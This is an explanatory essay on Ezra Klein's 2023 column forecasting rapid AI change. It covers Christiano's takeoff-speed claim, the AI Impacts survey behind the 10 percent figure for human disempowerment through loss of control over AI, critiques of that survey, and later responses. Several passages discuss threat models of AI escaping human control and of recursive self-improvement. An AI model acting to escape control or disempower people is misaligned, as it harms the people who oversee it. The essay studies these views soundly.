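# Ezra Klein's 2023 column "This Changes Everything" and its forecast of rapid AI change

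## What the column argued in March 2023

In "This Changes Everything", an opinion column the New York Times published on 12 March 2023, Ezra Klein argued that artificial intelligence might soon change society faster than people and institutions can respond. Klein is an American journalist who co-founded the news site Vox in 2014, moved to the Times in 2020, and hosts the interview podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*.

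OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. This started a race among the large technology companies to promote their own AI services, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. Klein's column appeared on 12 March 2023, two days before the release of GPT-4, a much stronger model, so he was writing about the older systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month halt, is dated 22 March.

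ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Klein used "artificial intelligence" loosely, for programs of this kind that seem intelligent to their users and come to shape much of daily life. He was concerned about the prospect of what researchers call transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, though he described the idea without using the term.

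### Fire, electricity and the improvement curve

Klein began with a claim by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, that AI is more profound than electricity or fire. He asked readers to suppose for a few minutes that Pichai was right. Pichai had made the remark at Davos on 24 January 2018, and the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) presents it as part of a case for optimism. The remark is weak evidence because Pichai was judging the importance of his own industry, but Klein used it only as a premise.

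Klein granted that expecting tomorrow to resemble today is nearly always right. He wrote that people have usually been able to look 10 or 20 years ahead as well, but he did not think they could do so now. He gave no evidence that people could usually see that far ahead in the past, and the claim is open to doubt, since someone in 1930 who tried to picture 1950 would have done badly.

Klein thought the present was different because of how fast AI was improving, which he considered the hardest thing about AI to appreciate. He expected the coming systems to make the existing ones look like toys. He gave no measurements of the improvement and relied on a quotation from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center. He also acknowledged that progress might still stall.

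### What Christiano had written

Christiano claimed that the intellectual world tends to "wildly overestimate" how long AI will take to go from "large impact on the world" to "unrecognizably transformed world". He thought this was more likely to take years than decades, and that there was "a real chance that it's months".

Christiano's claim is about the time between AI having a large impact on the world and the world becoming unrecognizable, but it gives no date for either. He did not define a large impact, and whether AI had already had one by March 2023 is a matter of opinion. Klein placed the quotation directly after his remarks on the improvement curve, where a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the world would be unrecognizable within a few years of 2023. The quotation also circulated without its original context. Bownds (2023) copied it as the first excerpt in *Is the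 hype over A.I. justified?*, a blog post published five days after the column.

The quotation comes from Christiano (2022), *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 19 June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT was released. Christiano was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on AI risk, with a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Klein quoted the first two sentences of the eighth agreement but left out the third, which would have supported his argument. In it, Christiano adds that such fast change makes it harder to get AI systems to pursue what people intend (the alignment problem), and that society does not seem prepared for the change.

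Christiano gives no argument for the claim at that point, but *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* supplies part of one two items later. He reasons that if the existing rate of progress continues, there will be little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and AI's share of intellectual work could grow from a tiny minority to a large majority over a few years. In his list of disagreements, however, he rejects Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap. He expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, and less impressive systems to show their abilities before the dangerous ones arrive.

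In the comments below the post, he also estimated when a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technical progress, might happen. He guessed there was about a 15 percent chance of one by 2030 and about a 40 percent chance by 2040. So in 2022 he thought it more likely than not that there would be no singularity by 2040. The transformation could be a long way off and still happen quickly once it began, but Klein's column only quoted him on its speed.

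### Covid, the developers and the summoning

Klein compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid lockdowns, when the crisis was plainly coming but life went on as usual, and anyone who told relatives to stock up sounded unhinged. He argued that human deliberation has a natural pace and that much breaks when events move too fast for it. Christiano had made a related point in the 2022 post: he expected no strong consensus about catastrophic AI risk until systems already posed a meaningful danger each year. The analogy explains well why people react late, but it is weaker evidence that AI called for a reaction, because health authorities were counting cases every day in early 2020 and Klein had no comparable count for AI.

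Klein drew on conversations with people who work on AI. He had regularly spent time with them since moving to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2018, and he found a community with an altered sense of time and consequence. Many of them feared calamity but kept building. Klein cited a 2022 survey in which the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that failure to control AI would cause human extinction or a comparable loss of power, and he asked who would work on a technology with such odds. When he pressed developers on the question, many answered from something like the AI's point of view, saying they felt a responsibility to usher a new form of intelligence into the world. Klein specified that many developers said this, not all, but his sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how common the attitude was.

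To describe this behaviour, Klein borrowed the image of summoning from his Times colleague Ross Douthat. In "The Return of the Magicians", published a week earlier on 5 March, Douthat had linked AI with UFOs and the psychedelic drug DMT. He saw in all three a wish to meet or invent a nonhuman mind that could help people make leaps they cannot make alone, much as earlier ages dreamed of binding a djinn or creating a golem. Livingston (2023), in *New Technologies, Old Attitudes*, remarked the same day that Douthat seemed to share the optimism and had not mentioned that such bargains always end badly for the humans. In Klein's version, which does include the danger, the programmers call even though they do not know what will come through the portal and believe it may be demons.

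### Crypto, a list of effects and the unreadable machine

Klein considered the objection that people working on AI had lost their perspective, and said this had often been his own response. He had seen it happen with cryptocurrency, where those closest to the code believed most fervently in claims that never made much sense. He argued that AI was different because crypto had always promised an unlikely future with little to support it in the present, whereas one could imagine AI's future by looking closely at what already existed.

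Klein supported this with a list of possible effects, pairing each question about the future with something that had already happened. He asked whether AI might bring a new era of science, and noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had predicted the structures of tens of thousands of proteins. He asked whether it might put millions out of work, as earlier automation had. On weapons, he wrote that existing systems would give guidance on biological ones to a user who asked cleverly enough. On AI taking control of social processes, he pointed to predictive policing and judicial sentencing, and on artificial companions, to a woman who had left her boyfriend after downloading the chatbot Replika. The examples differ a good deal in strength. The protein result is a large scientific achievement, while one person's break-up is weak evidence of how companions will affect a society.

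Klein himself saw little value in such lists. People can plan for what they can predict, and he expected what was coming to be "weirder" than that, largely because nobody understands the systems. He conceded that they can be described in general terms, as programs that make statistical predictions, but said their workings are hard to explain in detail. He quoted the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who points out in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* that a printout of everything a network does between input and output would run to billions of arithmetic operations and explain nothing to a human reader.

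He went further and wrote that it was unclear whether people could ever understand them. That claim is contested. Interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, existed in 2023, and in a 2022 post Christiano criticized Yudkowsky for being unreasonably pessimistic about it, while agreeing that the problem looks hard.

### The races, and Grace's case against fatalism

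Society might adjust to these changes if it had time, but Klein thought it did not, because the large technology companies were racing one another, and the United States and China were in a race of their own. The reasoning behind such a race is that if one company slows down, another will speed up. Klein thought this was circular, because fatalism makes the outcome seem inevitable, and that apparent inevitability becomes a reason to go faster.

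He illustrated the attitude with a line by Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher who had also run the 2022 survey, about people who are "arrogant enough to think that we might build a god-machine" and yet regard coordinating a slowdown as delusional. The line is satire, though out of context it could pass for Grace's own opinion. It comes from an imagined dialogue in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), where it belongs to a group called "Some people". They spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, give up, and then dismiss the suggestion that someone might stop the dangerous kind. Grace calls this an error, and Klein used the line in that sense.

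Grace objects that researchers meet enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treat political obstacles of perhaps similar size as the end of the discussion. She disputes the belief that valuable technologies always arrive, listing some that societies have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing half a million people a year worldwide. Grace notes that countries barely pursue human cloning even though they haven't explicitly agreed to abstain. Norms, stigma and similar local laws can largely hold a technology back without a treaty.

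Grace also doubts that the competition is an arms race in the strict game-theory sense. In her basic game, two players decide whether to build weapons. Building uses up one unit, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other, so building is the better choice whatever the other does. If any building destroys everything, a player does better to abstain, even when the other builds. Grace then sets the chance of destruction at 50 percent. A lone builder now expects to lose 1 unit, two builders expect to lose 6 each, and a player who abstains while the other builds loses 10. Each player then does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold if each side expects it.

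With the same payoffs, building is the better choice in every case as long as the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and abstaining is better in every case only above 90 percent. At the survey's 10 percent, the game is therefore still an arms race, which weakens it as an argument against racing. Grace says she made the numbers up, and the harm from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. In a fuller model of hers, the result is different at low odds. When unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the opponent puts everything into speed, the player's best choice is to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit also passes to the opponent's system.

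She could "go either way" on particular measures, tentatively favours some, and mainly wants people to think about slowing AI down. This supports Klein's attack on fatalism but doesn't show that a slowdown would succeed. Christiano, Klein's other authority, was gloomier about that. His list of agreements includes the statement that not building powerful AI requires a kind of geopolitical coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous.

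### What Klein asked for

Klein concluded that humanity must either adapt to these technologies faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow their development. He added that even doing both might not be enough.

Klein's demand was weaker than a call for a pause. Faster adaptation alone would meet it as he worded it, and he didn't propose a length of time, a limit on the power of models or a body to enforce one. Ten days later, the Future of Life Institute specified both a length of time and a limit. The only response Klein ruled out was ignoring the matter because life still felt normal.

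A week after the column, Klein recorded a 16-minute spoken version, which The Ezra Klein Show (2023) released on 19 March. GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, and Klein found its abilities stunning and in some cases chilling. The episode notes, New York Times Opinion's *My View on A.I*, stated the thesis more directly than the column had: he now believed that society was in a "potentially brief interregnum" before change became far faster than is safe. On this view, the present is the time to prepare, though Klein still did not say how long it would last. The following episode, The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out?*, featured the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper and covered practical questions, including whether to concentrate on slowing AI down and what regulation could do so.

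### Forecasts, reports, questions and recommendations

Checking the column against later events requires separating Klein's own predictions from the rest. Some of the most striking statements are other people's beliefs, which he reported with evident sympathy. He raised most of the concrete effects only as questions, usually beginning with "Could", so later events cannot prove him wrong about them.

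| Statement in the column | Kind | Time given |
|---|---|---|
| People can no longer picture the world 10 or 20 years out | Forecast | 10 or 20 years |
| Coming systems will make present ones look like toys | Forecast | None |
| What is coming will be weirder than the usual lists suggest | Forecast | None |
| AI is more profound than electricity or fire | Report of Pichai's view | None |
| The step from large impact to transformed world takes years, perhaps months | Report of Christiano's view | A duration with no starting date |
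| A 10 percent chance of extinction or similar loss of power | Report of a survey | None |
| New science, lost jobs, weapons and cyberattacks, AI companions, AI control of infrastructure | Questions | None |
| Adapt faster, or decide together to slow development | Recommendation | None |

Only the first row gives a countable period, which runs from March 2023 to 2033 or 2043. Even then, the forecast will be hard to score because it concerns what people can foresee, not a specific event. The forecast about toys is easier to test because it compares later systems with those of early 2023, though Klein set no deadline for it.

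## The survey behind the 10 percent figure

The 10 percent figure in Klein's column comes from a survey that Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran in the summer of 2022 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. According to the group's *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and set aside a random half of them for another survey. They contacted about 4,271 of the remaining researchers and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

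To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each of the 738 respondents a random selection of the questions. Only 162 people answered the one Klein quoted, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 survey and its 2023 repeat. The paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

### Two questions and two medians

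Those 162 people were asked the loss-of-control question, which was how probable they thought it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 10 percent. A different random group of 149 received the general extinction question, which covered the same outcomes but gave the cause only as "future AI advances". Their median answer was 5 percent, but Klein quoted only the 10 percent figure.

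These medians are in the wrong order. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Another is a war that people deliberately fight with AI weapons. Anyone who gives loss of control a 10 percent chance of ending humanity must therefore give AI as a whole at least a 10 percent chance. If all researchers followed this rule, the medians for the whole profession would too.

Two separate samples can have different medians even when they are drawn from researchers with the same opinions. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and pointed out that the median lies close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. Suppose half of all researchers would answer 5 percent or less to either question, and the other half 10 percent or more. In a random sample of about 150, the share answering 10 percent or more would usually fall between 42 and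 58 percent, so one group could easily have a median of 5 percent and the other a median of 10 percent.

AI Impacts gives noise of this kind as one possible explanation. The other is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. This habit can make a specific story about machines escaping human control seem more probable than the broad category it belongs to.

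The 2023 repeat provides a partial test. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues and heard back from 2,778, or 15 percent. The questions were almost identical, except for one new version that set a limit of 100 years.

| Question | 2022: answers, median | 2023: answers, median | Share giving at least 10 percent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control question | 162, 10 percent | 661, 10 percent | 51 percent |
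| General extinction question | 149, 5 percent | 1,321, 5 percent | 47 percent |
| Extinction within 100 years | – | 655, 5 percent | 41 percent |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI | 559, 5 percent | 2,704, 5 percent | 38 percent |

The reversal appeared again in a much larger sample, but the shares of respondents giving at least 10 percent differ by only four points, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. This slightly favours the representativeness explanation but doesn't rule out noise. Either way, the 10 percent that Klein quoted and the 5 percent that he left out measure nearly the same opinion.

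### What a median of 10 percent means

At least half of the 162 people answered 10 percent or more, and at least half answered 10 percent or less. The median answer doesn't show how far apart they were. The survey's question about the long-run effect of human-level AI gives a better idea of the spread. On that question, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, while 25 percent put it at zero.

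The loss-of-control question had no deadline, so the 10 percent covers the whole future. It also covers a loss of power comparable to extinction, as well as extinction itself. Klein kept that part of the wording, which people who repeat the figure often drop. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025 to defend the survey's methods, Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe.

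Other answers from the 2022 survey make it less puzzling that people build something they fear. On average, respondents gave good long-run outcomes a probability of 50 percent and bad ones 31 percent, so a typical respondent could see a serious danger and still expect the work to turn out well. Grace and colleagues report that 59 percent also thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The survey covered researchers who had published at two large conferences, a much wider group than the Bay Area developers Klein had been talking to.

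Later accounts turned the median into a claim about the whole field. "The AI Dilemma", a 2023 talk featuring the technology critic Tristan Harris, cited the survey three times. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the talk claimed that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" saw a chance of extinction of 10 percent or greater. Techdirt calls this false, and the claim is wrong about who answered the question, since only 162 people did. But it is not far off as an estimate of what all 738 would have answered, because AI Impacts picked the 162 at random and the long-run question gave a similar figure of 48 percent. Generalizing from the respondents to all AI researchers is a larger leap, because five out of six of the people contacted never replied.

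News coverage of the 2023 survey was similarly imprecise. A majority of researchers put the chance of an existential threat at 5 percent or more, and many of them put it a good deal higher, but Semafor reported that a majority thought the chance was 5 percent.

### Who answered and who did not

A low response rate matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Grace argues in the FAQ that 15 percent is normal or better for such a survey. She cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26 percent but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. This defence fits the 2023 survey better than the 2022 one, which AI Impacts sent to about 4,300 people and which had a response rate well below 26 percent.

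Critics also complained that only a few people had answered the extinction questions. Grace replies that the computer assigned the questions at random, so the smaller group is an unbiased sample of all respondents, and that nearly everyone in 2023 answered some version of the question. She is right, though a sample of 162 still leaves a wide margin of error.

People who quit the survey partway could also have skewed the results. In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished, and Grace calculates that the median would still be 5 percent even if everyone who quit or skipped the question had been among the least worried. She makes no such calculation for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. On the same worst-case assumption, the true 2022 median would lie at about the 31st percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which could be well below the published figure. Nothing suggests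 that the people who quit were all among the least worried, but the 2022 survey, which Klein cited, is more vulnerable to this bias than the 2023 survey.

The most serious suspicion is that researchers who already worried about AI were keener to take part. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the result:

- The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.
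- Only 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.
- Respondents who had thought about those impacts only a little, or very little, also gave a median of 5 percent.

The third point is the strongest, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote it. But it supports the 5 percent median, not the 10 percent in Klein's column. Concern also rises somewhat with attention to the subject. Grace and colleagues found a median of 9 percent among those who had thought a lot about the question, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Neither result shows whether thinking about the risk causes the concern or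 results from it.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation in 2023. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said she suspected that busy senior people would tend to do the same. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average author. But those who did respond held much the same views as other respondents. About 59 percent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.

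Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences devoted to AI and ethics. The 2023 survey added four venues, whose authors held much the same opinions as authors at the original two. None of the four is an ethics conference, so her objection still applies.

### Whether the questions were leading

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. The question about long-run effects includes that assumption, but the loss-of-control question does not, so this part of his criticism doesn't apply to the figure Klein used.

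Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answered that at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She later added in the FAQ that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor. She also wrote there that half of the respondents in 2023 had considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

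A more damaging framing effect comes from how the question presents odds. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave odds of extinction nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001 percent would enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. She also notes that, to her knowledge, the effect has turned up only once. Her first point works for people who have a tiny number in mind and round it badly, but less well for people who have no number in mind until somebody asks, and many respondents who had hardly thought about the subject may have been in that position.

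### Whether such guesses carry information

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) goes further and states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

The survey's results on timing support the doubters. In 2023, respondents as a group expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two events are almost the same. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues accept that such inconsistency counts against the accuracy of the forecasts, and that AI experts are not experts in forecasting.

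In the same study by Karger and colleagues, 88 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. AI specialists put it at 3 percent. Those questions covered only extinction, and only until 2100, which explains some, but probably not all, of the difference from 5 or 10 percent.

Grace defends the survey without claiming that its numbers are reliable. She argues that it disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that policy has to rest on some guess about the future, and she would rather use the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Her first argument is sound, and it is enough for Klein's purpose, since he was asking about the state of mind of people in the field. The survey is much weaker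 evidence that the danger really is 5 or 10 percent.

### Later surveys

In the largest later survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3 percent named an existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the earlier surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are more "normal" than public debate suggests.

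But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The same pattern appears in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list. Grace also criticizes the newer survey's methods, including its 4 percent response rate, though she is comparing it with her own work. O'Donovan and colleagues do show that a summary of researchers' opinions that mentions only extinction, as Klein's did, leaves out what most of them worry about first.

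People who attend events about these risks give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. The organizers had invited people who work on such risks, so the result does not represent the opinion of AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a slightly altered version of the general extinction question. The average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

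By September 2026, individual researchers were publicly giving such odds for a set period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. That is a much stronger claim than the median in Klein's column, which had no time limit and included outcomes short of extinction. It is harder to establish whether ordinary conference authors have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts surveyed them again in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were coming soon.

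## How readers responded and how Klein's view developed

People who already worried about AI valued the column for reaching readers who did not. One participant in an online discussion of AI safety had received it from a friend outside the field, who called it the scariest article so far and admitted they hadn't taken the subject seriously. This was one person's reaction, and other early readers disagreed with Klein.

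### Early replies

Bill Benzon, an independent scholar who writes about language and the mind, replied on the day the column appeared. In a post on his blog New Savanna, *How do people reconcile the linguistic fluency of LLMs* (2023), he argued that people without training in a field such as AI, neuroscience or philosophy have to take the models' fluent language at face value. He counted Klein among them, though he considered Klein a generally sophisticated writer. The column gives this charge little support, since Klein described the systems as programs that make statistical predictions.

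Benzon made a better argument about whether people can understand the models. He agreed that nobody could yet explain how they produce such fluent language, but he objected to treating this as "Holy Writ", a permanent truth about them. He believed that imagination and hard work would make the models understandable. The opposite belief scared him more than advanced AI did, because he thought it made people passive and therefore easy victims for demagogues. But Klein had written only that it was unclear whether people could ever understand the systems, and he had called for action, so Benzon was attacking a stronger claim than Klein had made.

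Bill McKibben, an environmental writer and campaigner, used Klein's reporting in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient* to argue that the world does not need AI. He had warned against AI and human genetic engineering 20 years earlier in his book *Enough*. He cited Klein's findings that the people building AI systems cannot follow what happens inside them and consider them potentially very dangerous. But he misreported the survey, in which the median estimate of the risk was ten percent. He wrote that ten percent of the builders thought AI might extinguish humanity, which made the concern look rarer than it was.

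McKibben objected mainly to the haste, asking why anyone needed DeepMind's protein structures so quickly. Some patients would die waiting for a drug if ordinary research took a generation or two longer, but he thought avoiding extinction justified that loss. On climate change, he argued that engineers had already made solar power, wind power and batteries cheap, and that people now needed the compassion to install them quickly. He concluded that humans are good enough as they are and that their special gift is being able to decide not to build something.

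Whether McKibben's bargain is a good one depends on how much danger a delay would remove and how many lives would be lost by waiting, and he estimated neither. Grace's example of the strep A vaccines shows that many lives could be lost. McKibben supported the pause letter and wrote on the day it began to circulate, so his essay is partly a response to it.

### Klein's doubts later in 2023

On 7 April, Klein answered listeners' questions, most of them about AI, in an episode described in The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). He had mixed feelings about the calls for a pause and worried less about rogue AI than about the incentives of the companies and countries developing it. He doubted that AI would make productivity soar. He thought of it "less as a normal technology" and more as a "hyper object", a term for something too vast and spread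 out to grasp as a whole.

He also considered a much longer timescale than in the column. New Savanna's *Ezra Klein reflects on AI* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he says that much office work already makes people act as machines, and that automation might eventually lead society to value them for other things. He spoke of this happening over 25 to 150 years, not two, five or 10. He warned that if automation impoverished the people it replaced, it would punish them for the benefit of AI's owners. This doesn't contradict the column outright, because technology can change in years even if values take generations. But less than a month after writing that AI "changes everything", Klein was making exceptions for productivity and for what people value.

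In mid-2023 Klein gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization whose podcast often covers AI risk, and explained how a slowdown might work, which the column had not done. He thought a politician who promised to slow AI down would lose the argument, but one who demanded better products could win it. He suggested that Congress could require developers to explain how their models work. Since developers did not know how to do that, the rule could keep the major systems off the market.

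Klein also suggested making developers liable for harm they could reasonably have predicted. He compared this with the law on microwave ovens, which holds a manufacturer responsible if a badly made oven explodes but not if somebody uses it as a club. He was more doubtful about independent audits, because he was far from convinced that auditors understood the models well enough, and passing an audit might give people false reassurance.

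In the interview, Klein also softened two claims from the column. He had written that existing systems would give guidance on biological weapons, but he now said he did not think they were good enough to be of real help. He was not convinced that the next jump in large language models would be big, and he thought a modest acceleration was more likely than a runaway one, though he said he didn't trust any view he held on that question. This was a considerable retreat, because the column's argument depended on how fast AI would improve.

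### Insiders and the hype objection

By March 2025 Klein was again expecting rapid progress. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), released on 4 March, he interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The episode's description defines AGI as a system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. People in AI laboratories, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials had told Klein that AGI would arrive in a couple of years, during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Klein attributed the date to these sources, but he said himself that humanity was on the cusp of an era unlike any before.

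Max Read, a journalist and technology critic, replied in his newsletter that insiders had been whispering such things for years and had little credibility left on timing. He also objected to the term AGI, which has no agreed test. Someone who says it is coming soon may mean a superintelligence, software that can do office work, or the point at which AI companies stop losing money. Read meant the last one seriously, because documents behind a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to the capability to earn about $100 billion in profits.

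Read also argued in *Q&A* (2025), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, that predictions that AGI is close help AI companies raise money, and that journalists who repeat them become part of the industry. Other critics apply this argument to AI alarm in general. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduced an interview with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru by asking whether the story of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Klein already knew the argument well in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that many AI ethicists saw people who fear superintelligence as participants, "wittingly or not", in a hype system that funnels money to a few companies.

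The 2023 column is open to criticism for its sources because Klein relied on anonymous developers and the head of Google and gave no measurements of progress. He admitted that he suspected people close to AI lose their perspective, and he answered that suspicion by contrasting AI with cryptocurrency. In 2025, Read asked for someone to explain why AI would succeed where crypto had failed, and Klein's contrast was a short version of that explanation. It gives a reason to take AI seriously but does not establish how fast AI will improve.

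The charge of advertising fits the column less well, because Klein portrayed developers as people who may be summoning demons, and one of his two remedies was an enforceable slowdown. A forecast can help a company raise money and still be true, so Read's argument justifies giving insiders' predictions less weight but doesn't justify believing the opposite. Read wrote in March 2025 that there was growing evidence that AI's capabilities were improving more slowly, a judgment that AI's mathematical results in 2026 have overturned.

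In October 2026 Klein interviewed David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI, where he led the team that documented what its models do and what risks they carry. Josh Marshall discussed the interview in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* and found Robinson a more promising witness than most. Robinson had joined in 2023 as a sceptic of both AI triumphalism and AI doom, and after three years he could no longer rule out catastrophe. But Marshall suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of his workplace's assumptions. Robinson had left OpenAI and wanted governments to regulate AI as strictly as nuclear power or aviation, so he was hardly promoting the company. Sincere insiders can still be wrong, however, which remains the best reason for caution about Klein's reporting.

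### AI as normal technology

Six weeks after the Buchanan episode, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that AI may become far more advanced but expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades, an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

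They distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, adoption is the decision to use them, and diffusion is their spread through the economy. Society feels the effects only after the technology has spread, and each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays better than any doctor. A company still has to build a product around it, hospitals have to buy the product, and regulators, insurers and staff have to change how they work. If, to use invented figures, the model took two years to develop, the product took three and adoption by hospitals took 20, doubling the speed of invention would cut the total only from 25 years to 24.

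Klein says little about these steps in the column and moves quickly from better models to a transformed society. Yet he shared one of the essay's main premises, that institutions move slowly. He concluded that AI would outrun them, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that they will slow AI's effects. Who is right depends on whether a given use of AI needs an institution's approval. A hospital can delay a diagnostic system, but it cannot delay a criminal who uses AI to break into its computers, and a lonely person needs nobody's approval to download a companion app. The essay therefore makes a strong case against rapid change in employment or medicine and a weaker one against Klein's concerns about cyberattacks, weapons and artificial companions.

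Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the response to catastrophic risks. They oppose drastic interventions against superintelligence, which they think would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their position conflicts with Klein's proposal for an enforceable slowdown, but not with his call to adapt faster.

Klein had made a similar argument about bottlenecks before the essay appeared. In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), recorded three days after the Buchanan episode came out, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI would first produce more than the next stage could handle. He expected AI to find much better drug candidates within five to 10 years, but testing them would require animals and human volunteers, who were already hard to find. Cowen suggested the government should prepare for AGI by laying people off. Klein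 wanted to see the technology working first and said it was not yet ready for core government systems in most cases. He expected the models to improve very rapidly and institutions to respond much more slowly.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) defended his framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

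### "Would You Press This Button?"

Klein returned to the benefits of AI in a column of 31 May 2026, "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands". According to a summary by the AI model Claude in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he argued that public debate had focused on preventing harm and neglected how AI could serve the public. He said those benefits would require deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power. Klein had called for a "public vision" of AI in April 2023, and in this column he began to describe what one would need.

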